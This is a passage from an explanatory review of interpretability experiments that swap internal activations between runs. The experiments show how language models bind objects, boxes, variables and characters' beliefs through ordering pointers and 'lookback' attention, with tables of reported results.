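In their boxes experiments, Prakash and colleagues studied the heads that turn a marker into an object. They worked backwards from Llama-7B's output on lists of seven boxes, using swaps from unrelated texts to find which connections between components matter most for the right answer.

After removing heads that contributed little, they had a circuit of 72 heads in four groups. The groups work in this order:

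| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| structure readers | 5 | the box label in the list | collect information about that part of the list |
| position detectors | 20 | the box label in the question | find the position of the right object |
| position transmitters | 7 | the last token | bring that position to the last token |
| value fetchers | 40 | the last token | attend to the object and copy it |

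When the researchers kept only this circuit and replaced the output of every other head with its average, the model got 66% right, the same as the full model. Random circuits of the same size scored zero. But the circuit is incomplete. Without the value fetchers, the full model still got 19% right, so other heads can partly replace them.

Prakash and colleagues tested what each group of heads passes on by using the three kinds of source question described earlier. With these questions, swapping a head should give a different answer depending on whether the head carries the object, the object's position or the box label. For each group, they trained a mask to select the heads whose swap gave the predicted answer. The mask for the object selected all 40 value fetchers, and the mask for position selected 14 of the 20 detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters. None of the three hypotheses fitted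 the structure readers, which are named for the tokens they attend to.

The same circuit therefore supports both kinds of swap. Copying the position transmitters' outputs should move the marker, and copying the value fetchers' outputs should move the object. Later work uses the term "lookback" for this way of fetching information with a pointer.

But the marker swap was far from reliable. In follow-up tests, the researchers copied the outputs of the five selected transmitters from slightly altered source texts.

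| Change to the source text | Answers as predicted |
|---|---|
| extra words between object and box | 38% |
| unrelated words at the start | 35% |
| three extra boxes named before the right one | 20% |
| the right object is "not in" its box | 18% |
| "Box C contains the disk" instead of "the disk is in Box C" | 16% |

Choosing one of the seven objects at random would give 14%. The transmitters seem to carry a position that extra words don't disturb much, but how the text connects the object to the box also matters. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model counts these connections from the start of the list. The evidence for this is modest. When the source list had an eighth item at the end, 31% of answers fitted a count from the start, and when the eighth item was at the beginning, 25% fitted a count from the end.

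Another experiment made swaps between two models reading the same text. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B are versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, and both answer 82% of the box questions correctly. Copying the value fetchers' outputs from either model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the fine-tuned model's level. These heads output the object, so the copy may just bring in the better model's answer. The result for the position transmitters is more informative, because they carry no finished answer but still produced a substantial gain. Fine-tuning appears to have improved the marker as well as the fetching.

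### Longer lists and other pointers

Order of mention works well as a marker in short lists, but becomes blurred in longer ones. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of entities and found that models combine it with two other kinds of pointer. They constructed pairs of texts for which each kind predicts a different answer:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question | Answer |
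|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Source | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the last-token vector from the source run into the base run, at the last layer before the model fetches the answer.

- A *positional* pointer says "second", so the base run should answer "jam".
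- A *lexical* pointer says "whatever goes with Ann", so the answer should be "ale".
- A *reflexive* pointer says "the word *pie*", so the answer should be "pie".
- If the swap has no effect, the answer stays "tea".

The reflexive pointer makes more sense for the question "Who loves tea?" after "Tim loves tea" than for cases where the model can already point to the answer. The vectors at "Tim" contain nothing about the tea, because the tea comes later, so the model cannot find Tim by searching for a name with tea attached. But the vectors at "tea" can hold a pointer back to Tim, which the model can pick up when "tea" appears in the question. The reflexive pointer may seem redundant when the model can already point to "pie", since it has then more or less solved the problem.

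The model would answer "pie" whether the copied vector held a reflexive pointer or the word itself. To distinguish the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the source's answer with "cod", which doesn't appear in the base text. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the layer they had chosen, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The later result rules out the possibility that the model suppresses words missing from its text, so the vector held a pointer at the earlier layer and the word itself at the next.

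With 20 groups, the positional pointer almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2 2B. Many of the other answers were near misses, such as the object one or two groups away. Where position was unreliable, the model relied more on the other two pointers, mainly the reflexive pointer when the answer came first in its group and the lexical pointer when it came last. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and in all ten tasks tested on two of these models.

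They then combined the three pointers in one causal model. If the copied vector points to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ by position, lexically and reflexively, the score of the candidate in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i = i_R]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on where $i_P$ is in the list. The lexical and reflexive pointers each raise the score of a single candidate. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to swaps on Gemma-2 2B, then compared predicted and measured probabilities on held-out combinations of the three pointers. In the table, 1 means the predicted and measured distributions are identical.

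| Causal model | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three pointers | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| without the lexical pointer | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| without the reflexive pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| position only, as one exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| every candidate equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

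Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise the gap between their full model, which averages 0.95, and the exact positional model, which averages 0.44. That comparison makes order of mention look worse than it is, because the exact model puts all its probability on one candidate and the measure penalises every near miss heavily. Spreading the probability over nearby positions raises the score to between 0.69 and 0.84 without any other pointer. This fairer comparison still favours the full model, especially when the answer comes first or last in its group.

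The pairs also force the three pointers to disagree, which they don't do in ordinary text. When the researchers made position agree with the pointer that matters most for the question, the model consistently gave the answer both pointed to. The experiment is therefore a good way to identify the pointers, but it doesn't mean the model is wrong about the middle of a list 80% of the time.

These results help explain why earlier work found such clear evidence for a single marker. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs, so nearly every item was at the beginning or end of the list. The seven-box lists have a middle, which may partly explain why the marker swaps by Prakash and colleagues succeeded so seldom.

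Spreading the list out weakens the pointers further. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences with no relevant entities between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The lexical pointer lost influence, and the positional one almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest this may be why language models tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long text.

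## Swapping states that change as the text goes on

If the contents of the boxes never change, a swap tests only how the model retrieves a fact. If a later sentence moves an object, the model has to work out the current contents, and an experimenter can swap them only if the model has stored them somewhere. The model might keep a record of every box and update it after each sentence. Or it might combine the relevant sentences only when it reaches the question, in which case no vector in the middle of the story holds the current contents.

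### Looking for the current contents

Tang and colleagues searched for a running record in Llama-3.1 70B and in CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama trained further on program code. They used a variant of the boxes data with up to 12 instructions to put, remove or move objects, followed by a question such as "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes on the vector at the last token. These are the results for CodeLlama, counting only objects that the text mentions:

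| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| which of the seven boxes holds the object, if any | below 30% | about 12% |
| whether the object is in the box the question asks about | about 90% | about 50% |

Other probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned anywhere, so the vector contains some information about the whole story, but that information is not organised by box.

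The 90% overstates how well the probes did, because most mentioned objects are not in the box in question. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they placed there were correct. Probes for a box's current contents did much worse at the box number in each instruction that changes the contents, where they found 29% of the objects and only 13% of their positive answers were right.

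The model could also apply the instructions one after another in successive layers once it has read the question. If it does, the contents before the last instruction should become readable at an earlier layer than the final contents. Tang and colleagues found no such order, even though they looked only at texts the model answered correctly. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel at the last token.

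This conclusion rests on probes, which would miss a record that is spread over several tokens or stored in a non-linear form. The models were also poor at the task, and a model that tracks boxes well might do it differently. When one instruction affected the box and it was not empty at the end, CodeLlama listed its exact contents 12.6% of the time, falling to 2.4% with seven such instructions. Llama-3.1 70B scored 91% and 57% with two worked examples in the prompt, but the researchers probed it without examples, where it scored 29% and 26%.

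### Two pointers for one box

The put instruction is well suited to a swap. In one pair from the study, each text lists objects and their boxes, gives two put instructions, and then asks what Box 1 contains. The table shows only part of each list.

| | First in the list | Second in the list | First put instruction | Second put instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | apple, Box 1 | jade, Box 2 | map, Box 3 | photo, Box 1 |
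| Source | cake, Box 3 | orange, Box 1 | pear, Box 1 | pin, Box 3 |

In the source, Box 1 holds the second object in the opening list and the first object that someone puts into a box. Tang and colleagues copied the vector at the last token of the source into the base run.

| What the copied vector supplies | Predicted objects |
|---|---|
| the objects themselves | orange, pear |
| their places in the text | jade, map |
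| nothing the model uses | apple, photo |

In the middle layers, the swap made the model predict the jade and the map. So the vector carried two ordering IDs, one for each kind of sentence, and the base run used them to look up its own objects. In the last ten or so of CodeLlama's 40 layers, the swap transferred the orange and the pear from the other input.

The researchers then used a mask over principal components to find which part of the vector carries the places. They trained one mask to transfer the place of the object from the opening list, and another to transfer the place of the object put in later. Each mask transferred both places about equally well, and nearly as well as the whole vector did. The subspaces the two masks selected overlapped most at layers 15 to 25. Gemma-2 2B gave similar results.

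The model therefore seems to process "Put the photo in Box 1" as another entry in the list. Many of the attention heads that fetch the object are also the same for both kinds of sentence. The heads that first link an object to its box are mostly different, but they performed much the same function when the researchers swapped them between the two circuits.

Swapping at this token therefore changes where the model looks up the contents, and there is no sign of a complete list that could be swapped before the lookup. The lookup is also unreliable. On texts with a single put instruction, CodeLlama's first word was a correct object 91% of the time, but it gave the full contents only 19% of the time. It usually named either the original objects or the new one, but not both. The swap experiments used only texts where the first word was correct.

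### Why removal resists a swap

A model that handles "Remove the jar from Box 2" correctly does not name the jar. This is hard to test with a swap, since many kinds of disturbance can stop a model from naming something, and editing the instruction often produces an impossible story. Tang and colleagues tried such a swap by copying the vectors of the whole remove sentence from a source text, to see whether the sentence passes on the removed object's place in the list. At the best layer, about 15% of 200 swaps gave the predicted answer.

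They then measured how adding a sentence that removes an object from a box changes the logits at the last token. Most objects in the text became more likely, perhaps because the extra sentence makes it clearer that the answer should be one of them. The removed object gained least, so it dropped in the ranking. It also dropped, but less, when the sentence removed it from a box the question did not ask about.

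To find the source of this effect, the researchers trained probes to tell whether an object was absent from a box, present in it, or removed from it. The probes detected "removed" at two tokens of the remove sentence, the object and the box number. The researchers then erased the directions the probes used, at one token and one layer at a time. Erasing them at the object in an early layer made the model name the removed object again. Erasing them at the box number did not, although the probes were at least as accurate there. Erasing them in many layers at once also failed to make the model name the object, as did pushing the vector towards "present".

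So the important signal is a *removal tag* on the object. The model has not yet read "Box 2" when it reaches "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", so the tag cannot depend on which box the instruction names. This causes no errors in the original boxes data because each object appears only once, so removing it from its box is the same as removing it from the world.

It should cause errors in other texts. To check, Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts of each of three kinds. In the table, an object is "lost" if the model wrongly leaves it out. The last column shows how often erasing the tag at the best single layer brought a lost object back.

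| Text | Lost (13B / 70B) | Brought back (13B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% / 49% | 66% / 59% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each hold a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% / 27% | 73% / 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% / 1% | 24% / 50% |

The second row is the clearest confirmation because the instruction is legal, the right answer is obvious, and erasing the tag fixes nearly three-quarters of the failures in both models. In the first row, a reader might also assume that the writer gave the wrong box number and meant for the hat to be removed.

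The third row fits the smaller model only. If a removal tag always suppressed its object, the larger model should lose the peach too, but it almost never does. It must have some way of letting the later put instruction override the tag. The larger model's 50% repair rate comes from about three failures, so it means little. The researchers suggest that the smaller model's failures are hard to repair because that model also has to get the order of the two instructions right, and erasing a tag can't help with that.

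They also see signs of a weaker suppression that does depend on the box, since an object drops further in the ranking when the instruction removes it from the box in question. They did not find which components cause this.

### Models trained to track an order

A model trained specifically to track a changing state may learn a different solution. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers to output the order of three or five objects after each of up to 100 rearrangements. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text. The researchers chose this task partly because many other tracking problems can be translated into rearrangements of five objects.

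Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differ only in the first rearrangement. This difference always changes the final order, because rearrangements are reversible, so the same later steps can never turn two different orders into the same one. They ran the model on the altered sequence and, at one layer, replaced the vectors for every token up to a given position with those from the original sequence. They measured how far this moved the model's preference, from 0 (the altered sequence's answer) to 1 (the original sequence's answer).

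How far along the sequence one has to copy depends on how the model combines the steps. It could apply one rearrangement per layer. It could also work in pairs, because grouping doesn't affect the result:

$$a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$$

The first layer then combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the second combines pairs into fours, and so on. For a sequence of eight, these are the numbers of tokens that the swap has to cover to restore the answer:

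| Vectors copied after layer | One step per layer | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

In the trained models, this number grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if the models use the pairing method. Probes at deeper layers could likewise read the orders from exponentially longer sequences. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. At one step per layer, Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, could have reached only the first 13 orders, while pairing covers 100 steps in seven layers.

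The information a swap transfers depends on the layer and token where it is made. After the second layer, the vector at the fourth token holds the combined effect of steps 1 to 4, which gives the current order. The vector at the eighth token holds the combined effect of steps 5 to 8, a rearrangement that does not determine where any object is. That token holds a complete state only after the third layer.

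Some of the models also used a shortcut based on *parity*, which is whether a rearrangement amounts to an even or an odd number of exchanges of two objects. To find the parity of the final order, a model only has to count the odd rearrangements, in any sequence. These models worked out the parity by about layers 3 to 5 and used pairing for the rest.

The two kinds of model could be told apart only when the original and altered sequences ended in orders of different parity. If the parities matched, both kinds gave the same exponential pattern. If they differed, copying an early stretch of tokens after those layers left the shortcut models with an answer of the wrong parity, because the last token already held the parity of the altered sequence. Li and colleagues caution that a model using the proposed method must match these patterns, but that matching them doesn't prove a model uses it.

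A model trained on such a task may not learn to track the exact state. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained a transformer on the 24 possible orders of four objects for five million updates. It was accurate on the exact order only up to about the ninth step. From step 17 to step 100, it got the parity right 99.67% of the time. When it did, it picked the right order 8.28% of the time, about the same as guessing among the 12 orders with that parity. A swap late in such a sequence would probably transfer the parity and little else.

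Zhang and Li also trained recurrent networks, which pass a single state vector from each input to the next, so anything they track must be in that vector. In a task with 60 possible states, one network grouped the states into 20 classes of three and encoded the class in a three-dimensional subspace. The researchers swapped the vector's component in this subspace between two runs, then gave both runs the same further inputs. The later predictions followed the swapped-in class, updated by those inputs. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to swapping a running state, although the network tracked only the class, not the exact state.

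### Following a chain of assignments

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) uses short computer programs. Each has 16 lines such as "b = 8" or "q = b", and a final line that asks for the value of one variable. Finding that value can take up to four steps, and other lines form chains that lead elsewhere. A 12-layer transformer trained only on these programs answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

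The source program is the same except for the number at the start of the relevant chain. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q and asks for z, the source might have b = 3. The researchers copied the vector at one layer and one token, and counted a success if the model answered 3. The number moved through the program roughly like this:

| Token | Layers at which the number is there |
|---|---|
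| "8" in b = 8 | up to about 6 |
| "b" in q = b | 7 and 8 |
| "q" in z = q | 8 and 9 |
| "z" in the question | 10 |
| the colon after "z" | after layer 11 |

From the second row on, the copied token is the same letter in both programs, so the swap isn't equivalent to editing the text. The number must have reached that token from an earlier line. This is much closer to step-by-step processing than what Tang and colleagues saw in the boxes task.

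It did not happen in every program. If the answer was on the first line, the model mostly sent that number straight to the end, and swapping the vector at the final colon as early as layer 2 changed the answer more than 80% of the time. The model had learned this shortcut early in training and the shortcut persisted, so Wu and colleagues analysed those programs separately.

In programs with four steps, swaps at single tokens could trace the number only as far as the second line of the chain. The model, which had trained on chains of at most four steps, also remained accurate on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not in the first lines. Its 12 layers can't follow 13 steps at one step per layer, so it must combine some steps or find the answer another way.

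Wu and colleagues then looked for separate subspaces for the number and the variable's name. They used classifiers to select 10 principal components that predicted the number and 26 that predicted the name. Swapping only the number components gave the intended result in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87.08%.

The model follows the chain it needs, but probes found no sign that it keeps all 26 variables up to date. At the end of each line, even at the best layer, the probes could read the values of only 30.87% of the variables that had one, and they recovered the whole set of values 8.90% of the time. Part of that 8.90% may come from the first line of each program, where only one variable has a value.

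### Why the models differ

Tang and colleagues conjecture that the wording of the boxes task explains why their models don't process changes in order. The instructions name the object they act on, and the answer always appears in the text, so the models may not need to work out intermediate states. Tang and colleagues did not test this, but the structure of the task makes it plausible. Each object is unique, so the last sentence that mentions it shows where it ends up, and a model can find that sentence without knowing what any box held in between.

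The effect of a rearrangement such as "move the first object to fourth place" on any particular object depends on all the earlier steps, because they determine which object is first. Likewise, "z = q" doesn't contain the number, so the model has to find the value of q before it can answer. In both tasks, looking up the last relevant line isn't enough.

The training also differed. Li and colleagues trained their models to give the full order after every step, which makes a complete state useful at every token. In the program task, the model only had to give one variable at the end, and it tracked one chain. CodeLlama and Llama had learned from general text and code, and in the boxes task they didn't have to give the contents of any box until the final question. These differences in training could explain the results as well as the wording does.

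One could separate the two explanations by fine-tuning the same model on two versions of the boxes task, each with a question only at the end. One version would name every object that moves, and the other would use instructions such as "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3". If Tang and colleagues are right about the wording, intermediate contents should appear only in the second version. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the pairing method on situations described in ordinary language.

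## Swapping a character's belief between stories

Characters can hold different beliefs about what is in the same box, depending on what each of them did and saw, so the model has to connect the contents to a character as well as to a container. In their CausalToM experiments, Prakash and colleagues used swaps to find out how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 80 layers, makes this connection.

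In the story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and Carla then fills an opaque cup with coffee. In the *no-visibility* setting, the story ends there. Bob has a belief about the bottle but none about the cup, so the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". In the *explicit-visibility* setting, two more sentences state whether each character can observe the other's actions. If Bob can observe Carla, the answer becomes "coffee".

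The prompt spells out these rules. It explains that characters form a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and it tells the model to answer "unknown" otherwise. Even so, many models do badly. These are some of the accuracies over ten runs of 100 stories:

| Model | No visibility | Explicit visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |
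| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| OLMo-2 32B Instruct | 81% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53% | 39% |

The paper's main text gives a higher figure, 99%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct with explicit visibility. The researchers ran swaps only on the first three models, and only on stories the model answered correctly. The other models may fail because they work differently.

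### Pointer, address and payload

A language model processes the facts in a story before it processes the question that determines which one it will need. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is why it would learn to store facts where it can retrieve them later. They call this retrieval step a *lookback*.

A lookback starts with a piece of reference information, such as a marker for "second character". The model copies this marker to two tokens. One copy, the *address*, goes to an earlier token that also holds the *payload*, the information the model needs later. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to the later token where the model needs it. Because the pointer matches the address, attention can copy the payload to the later token.

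In an attention head, the vector $h_t$ at the later token produces a *query*, and the vector $h_s$ at each earlier token produces a *key*. The head's attention weight from $t$ to $s$ is

$$\alpha_{t \to s} \propto \exp\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad q_t = W_Q h_t, \quad k_s = W_K h_s$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The pointer is the part of $h_t$ that shapes the query, and the address is the part of $h_s$ that shapes the key. If the number inside the exponential is 6 for the token with the matching address and 1 for the only other candidate, the weights are 99.3% and 0.7%. The head then adds

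$$W_O \sum_s \alpha_{t \to s} W_V h_s$$

to the residual stream at the later token, so it brings over almost nothing except the payload from the matching token.

If the model works this way, copying a payload from another run should change what it fetches. Copying only the pointer, or swapping the addresses of two tokens, should make it fetch from a different place. If the pointer and the addresses change together, the model should fetch from the same place as before, because they still match.

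The causal model for the no-visibility stories has two lookbacks:

1. Mark each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind (its ordering ID).
2. At each drink, store the markers of its character and container as an address, with the drink's own marker as the payload.
3. Take the markers of the character and the container named in the question, and bring them to the last token as a pointer.
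4. Find the drink whose address matches, and fetch its marker. This is the *binding lookback*.
5. Use that marker as a new pointer, find the drink again, and fetch the word itself. This is the *answer lookback*.

The published pseudocode has no rule for a question such as "What does Bob believe the cup contains?", where the pointer combines the first character with the second container and matches neither address. Presumably the model answers "unknown" when it finds no match.

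Before testing this program, the researchers traced roughly where the relevant information travels. In one test, the story is about David and Carla but the question asks what Bob believes, so the answer is "unknown". The source story has Bob in David's place. Copying the vectors at Bob's name from the source run changed the answer to "beer". Similar swaps for containers and drinks showed that the last token first receives information about the character and the container, which information about the drink replaces in later layers. This tracing can't identify what the vectors contain along the way.

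### From the answer back to the characters

The main experiments use the story about Bob's beer and Carla's coffee as the base, with the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The answer is "coffee". In every source story, the question stays the same, but Carla acts first and Bob second.

| Vectors copied | Drinks in the source | Predicted answer | Layers where it held |
|---|---|---|---|
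| last token (payload) | tea, water | tea | after 56 |
| last token (pointer) | tea, water | beer | 34 to 52 |
| both drinks | coffee, beer | beer | 33 to 38 |
| characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | tea, water | beer | 20 to 34 |

The payload result in the first row mainly shows when the finished answer reaches the last token, which is after layer 52 and by layer 56.

Making the same swap on the same pairs a few layers earlier gave "beer" almost every time, an answer that neither run gives on its own. At those layers, the last token therefore holds a pointer to a place in the order of mention, not yet the word itself.

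The researchers also used a mask over singular vectors to find smaller subspaces that would have the same effect. Of 8,192 dimensions, 20 were enough for the pointer and 33 for the payload. Prakash and colleagues reported subspaces of 9 and 30 dimensions for this experiment in the 2025 preprint, so the sizes probably depend on details of the search. The researchers also compared the pointer subspace with the weights that attention heads use to form their queries. The heads whose weights best matched it were in later layers, as the program requires, but such a match doesn't show that a head uses the pointer.

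This pair doesn't show which marker the last token holds. In the source story, Carla is the first character, the cup is the first container and the tea is the first drink. The copied vector would lead to "beer" whether it holds the marker for the first drink, as in the program, or still holds the markers for the first character and the first container.

The swap at the drinks tests for the addresses by copying each drink's vector from a story with the two events reversed. After the swap, the address at "beer" is "second character, second container", while the question's pointer for Carla and the cup is unchanged. The model should therefore retrieve "beer", and it did so most reliably when the swap was made at layers 33 to 38. At earlier layers, the markers for the characters and containers have apparently not yet reached the drinks.

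The fading of the effect after layer 38 is harder to explain. Once the binding lookback is over, the last token should hold the marker "second drink", and the swapped vector at "beer" should carry the same marker. The answer lookback doesn't happen until layers 52 to 56, so according to the program, the swap should keep producing "beer" for another dozen layers or so. Perhaps the model finds the word in the last step by something other than a marker in the drink's vector. It might use the word's position in the text, which is much the same for the first drink in every story built from this template.

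In the last experiment in the table, the researchers copied the vectors at the characters and containers. These vectors hold the markers from which the model makes both the pointer and the addresses. To change only the pointer, the researchers kept the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" as they were in the undisturbed base run. Carla and the cup then had the marker "first" instead of "second", so the question pointed to the first drink, and the answer became "beer" at layers 20 to 34.

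They then repeated the swap without holding the drinks fixed. The addresses should now change along with the pointer, so the two should still match and the answer should remain "coffee". As predicted, the swap no longer reliably produced "beer".

This control also helps with a weakness of two-drink stories, where a swap could produce "beer" merely by disrupting "coffee". If copying the characters and containers had only damaged the computation, the damage should have appeared whether or not the drinks were held fixed.

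These four experiments also don't show whether the model uses the character or the container to find the drink. Carla is asked about her own cup, so the model could find the right drink from the word "cup" and ignore Carla altogether. The swaps don't separate the two either, because the characters and containers change places together.

Further experiments in the paper's appendices change the character's marker and the container's marker separately. They start with questions about the other character's container, where the answer is "unknown". Changing only the character's marker made the model name the drink in that container, and changing only the container's marker made it name the drink that the character had poured. The program predicts both results, because in each case the two halves of the pointer match the same drink. The model must therefore be using both the character and the container.

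Intervening at the character's name or the container's name in the question could also change the answer. So the pointer seems to travel from the story to the question, and from there to the last token.

### When one character can see the other

If Carla can observe Bob, she should know what is in his bottle although she never touched it. To test how the model handles this, the preprint gives the following pair:

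| | Carla's cup | Bob's bottle | Can Carla observe Bob? | What does Carla believe the bottle contains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | beer | coffee | no | unknown |
| Source | tea | water | yes | water |

If a swap transfers only the fact that Carla can observe Bob, the answer should be "coffee", which again matches neither run's answer. The researchers copied the vectors at three sets of tokens.

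| Tokens copied | Layers where the answer was "coffee" |
|---|---|
| the visibility sentences | 10 to 23 |
| the question and the answer prompt | after 31 |
| both | from 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, copying either the visibility sentences or the question alone did not change the answer, but copying both did. Prakash and colleagues explain this with a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*. They propose that the model writes a *visibility ID*, a marker for the relation between the observing and observed characters, into the visibility sentences. Up to layer 23, this is the only copy, so replacing it changes everything that follows. The model then keeps one copy in the sentences as an address and sends another to the question as a pointer.

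From that point, a swap at one end creates a mismatch:

1. If the experimenter copies only the visibility sentences, the address comes from the source and the pointer from the base. They don't match, the model fetches nothing, and the answer remains "unknown".
2. If the experimenter copies only the question, the pointer comes from the source and the address from the base. Again there is no match.
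3. If the experimenter copies both, the pointer and the address both come from the source. They match, and Carla gets access to what Bob did.

By layer 31, the model has fetched the payload and stored it at the question, so copying the question alone is enough.

The success of the combined swap does little to distinguish between possible mechanisms. Llama processes tokens from left to right, so the visibility sentences can affect the answer only through their own vectors and those at later tokens. The combined swap copies all of these, so under almost any mechanism it would bring in the fact that Carla can observe Bob. The result does show that the copied vectors can work with the contents of a different story, since the answer was "coffee" and not "water".

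Each swap fails on its own, which is better evidence for a lookback because it shows that the model needs information from both places in these layers. A pointer and an address that have to match would explain this, but so would a gradual transfer in which part of the visibility information reaches the question by layer 24 and the rest by layer 31. Copying only the queries or only the keys of the attention heads involved would be a more direct test.

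The swap only starts to work at layer 10, which also needs explaining. Copying the visibility sentences before the first layer is the same as changing "cannot" to "can", which should give "coffee" straight away. The slides for the paper, *LLMs use Lookbacks to solve simple Theory of Mind tasks* by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, show a pair of stories that would account for the delay. The base story is about Karen and Max, while the source is about Carla and Bob. In the lowest layers, the model would receive the information that Carla can observe Bob, which doesn't help answer a question about Karen. If the swap starts to work once the model has replaced the names with markers for "first character" and "second character", that is further evidence for the markers.

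Prakash and colleagues think the visibility lookback fetches the marker of the observed character, which the model could then use to find that character's drink, but this is still unsettled. To investigate, they blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences and measured how often the visibility swap still worked. The success rate fell in every case. Part of this drop is expected, because the sentence names both characters and has to collect their markers, which form by about layer 15. But the success rate stayed low beyond that layer, especially when they blocked both the sentence about Bob's action and the first visibility sentence, so the second visibility sentence must be collecting something else too.

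With only two characters, this swap can't establish what the payload is. It could be "the other character", "the other container" or "the other drink", since all three lead to the coffee. It could even be a simple signal that Carla knows everything in the story. A story in which Carla can observe Bob but not a third character would separate these possibilities.

### Other stories and models

To check whether the results depend on the CausalToM template, Prakash and colleagues also used BigToM, an existing set of belief stories. Its plots are hard to edit, and they could repeat only some of the experiments on it. For the pointer, they used two completely different stories. The base run's answer was "almond milk", the second of two possible contents, and the source run's answer was the first of the two in its story. Copying the last token's vector from the source run into the base run made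 the model answer "oat milk", the first content in the base story.

| Swap | CausalToM | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| pointer at the last token | 34 to 52 | 33 to 51 |
| finished answer at the last token | after 56 | after 59 |
| visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 | up to 17 |
| question only | after 31 | after 26 |
| visibility sentence and question | from 10 | all layers |

The close agreement suggests that the model uses the same sequence of steps on both kinds of story. The BigToM pair also makes it less likely that the pointer is just an exact token position, because two unrelated stories usually don't have their contents at the same positions.

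However, the marker for the right answer occupied significantly different subspaces at the last token in the two data sets. An experimenter therefore could not expect a pointer subspace learned on CausalToM stories to work for reading or changing beliefs in other text. Feng and Steinhardt's binding markers also transferred only partly between subjects. As far as these experiments show, the shared part is the order of the steps and roughly the layers where they happen.

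The researchers repeated the CausalToM experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same pattern. Qwen comes from a different company, Alibaba, and is a fifth the size of the main model, so the mechanism isn't limited to Llama or to very large models. In these replications, the researchers copied only whole vectors because searching for subspaces would have taken too much computing power. They therefore didn't test whether the markers also occupy small subspaces in these models.

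Qwen also passed the no-visibility experiments on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. With a third drink, a swap that only disrupted the correct answer would be less likely to produce the predicted one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order of mention becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists, but these stories don't test that because every item is at or next to an end.

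None of the three models could consistently solve the three-character stories with visibility sentences, so the researchers did not run swaps on those stories. Those swaps could have identified the visibility payload.

Eighty pairs per experiment are enough to support the near-perfect results, since a swap that succeeds on all 80 very probably works on more than 95% of such pairs. They are weak evidence about stories that don't follow the few CausalToM templates. The boundaries between layers are also approximate, since they depend on the threshold chosen to separate failure from success on a rising or falling curve.

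### Belief tracking or binding

In the no-visibility stories, characters form beliefs only from their own actions, so "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" has the same answer as "What did Carla put in the cup?" A model can answer every such question by connecting a person, a container and a drink, without treating beliefs differently from actions.

The binding and answer lookbacks fit this description. On the paper's project page, Prakash and colleagues note that their earlier boxes study had already found a step similar to the answer lookback. That study didn't involve beliefs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the same kind of step in their lists. So the swaps in these stories are best read as evidence of general binding applied to a sentence that contains the word "believe".

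The visibility stories require more, because Carla did nothing to the bottle and the model can't get "coffee" by looking up her own actions. It has to use a sentence about who can observe whom to give her access to a fact tied to Bob, which is part of working out what someone believes.

Steele and colleagues found a similar division in smaller models. When the text states a belief, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", the value reaches the answer regardless of what Anna could see. When the model has to infer the belief, changing which event Anna saw changed the answer in 99% of cases. The models therefore seem to need the lookback through visibility to infer a belief, but only ordinary binding to repeat one.

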